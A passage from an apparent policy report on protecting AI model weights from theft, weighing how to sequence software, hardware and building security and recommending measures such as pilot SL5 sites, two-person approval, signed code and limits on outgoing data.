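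Much of the disagreement disappears when a developer decides separately what to start first and what to finish first. If better software security takes six months and a secure building takes three years, a developer that starts both now will have the software protections in six months and everything in three years. Finishing the software work before starting the building would delay completion by six months, while putting all its people on the building would leave the fastest-growing threats unaddressed for three years. When run together, the two projects compete mainly for money and the time of a few security engineers.

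Governments could pay for full-scale SL5 data centres, the most expensive part of the defence. Nevo estimates that these would cost tens of billions of dollars, and wants the US government to own them. He recommends securing software, hardware, people and buildings at the same time, and suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Rosen and Covino recommend a similar pilot. A pilot would show which protections work before anyone pays for the full-scale data centres.

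Several measures are high priorities on either view. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve important operations on the weights and allow only tested and signed code to run in an enclave. The signing requirement would have blocked the program that the Binance attackers started with a stolen token, unless they had also got it signed. Nevo also wants limits on how fast anyone, including employees, can read the weights.

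The hardware limit on outgoing data is arguably the defence to put first. It slows down a thief who got in through a software flaw, a stolen login or an employee's account, even if nobody has noticed the theft. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the building still needs physical security. A developer could fit such limits to its existing storage machines while it negotiates with chip makers and looks for a site.
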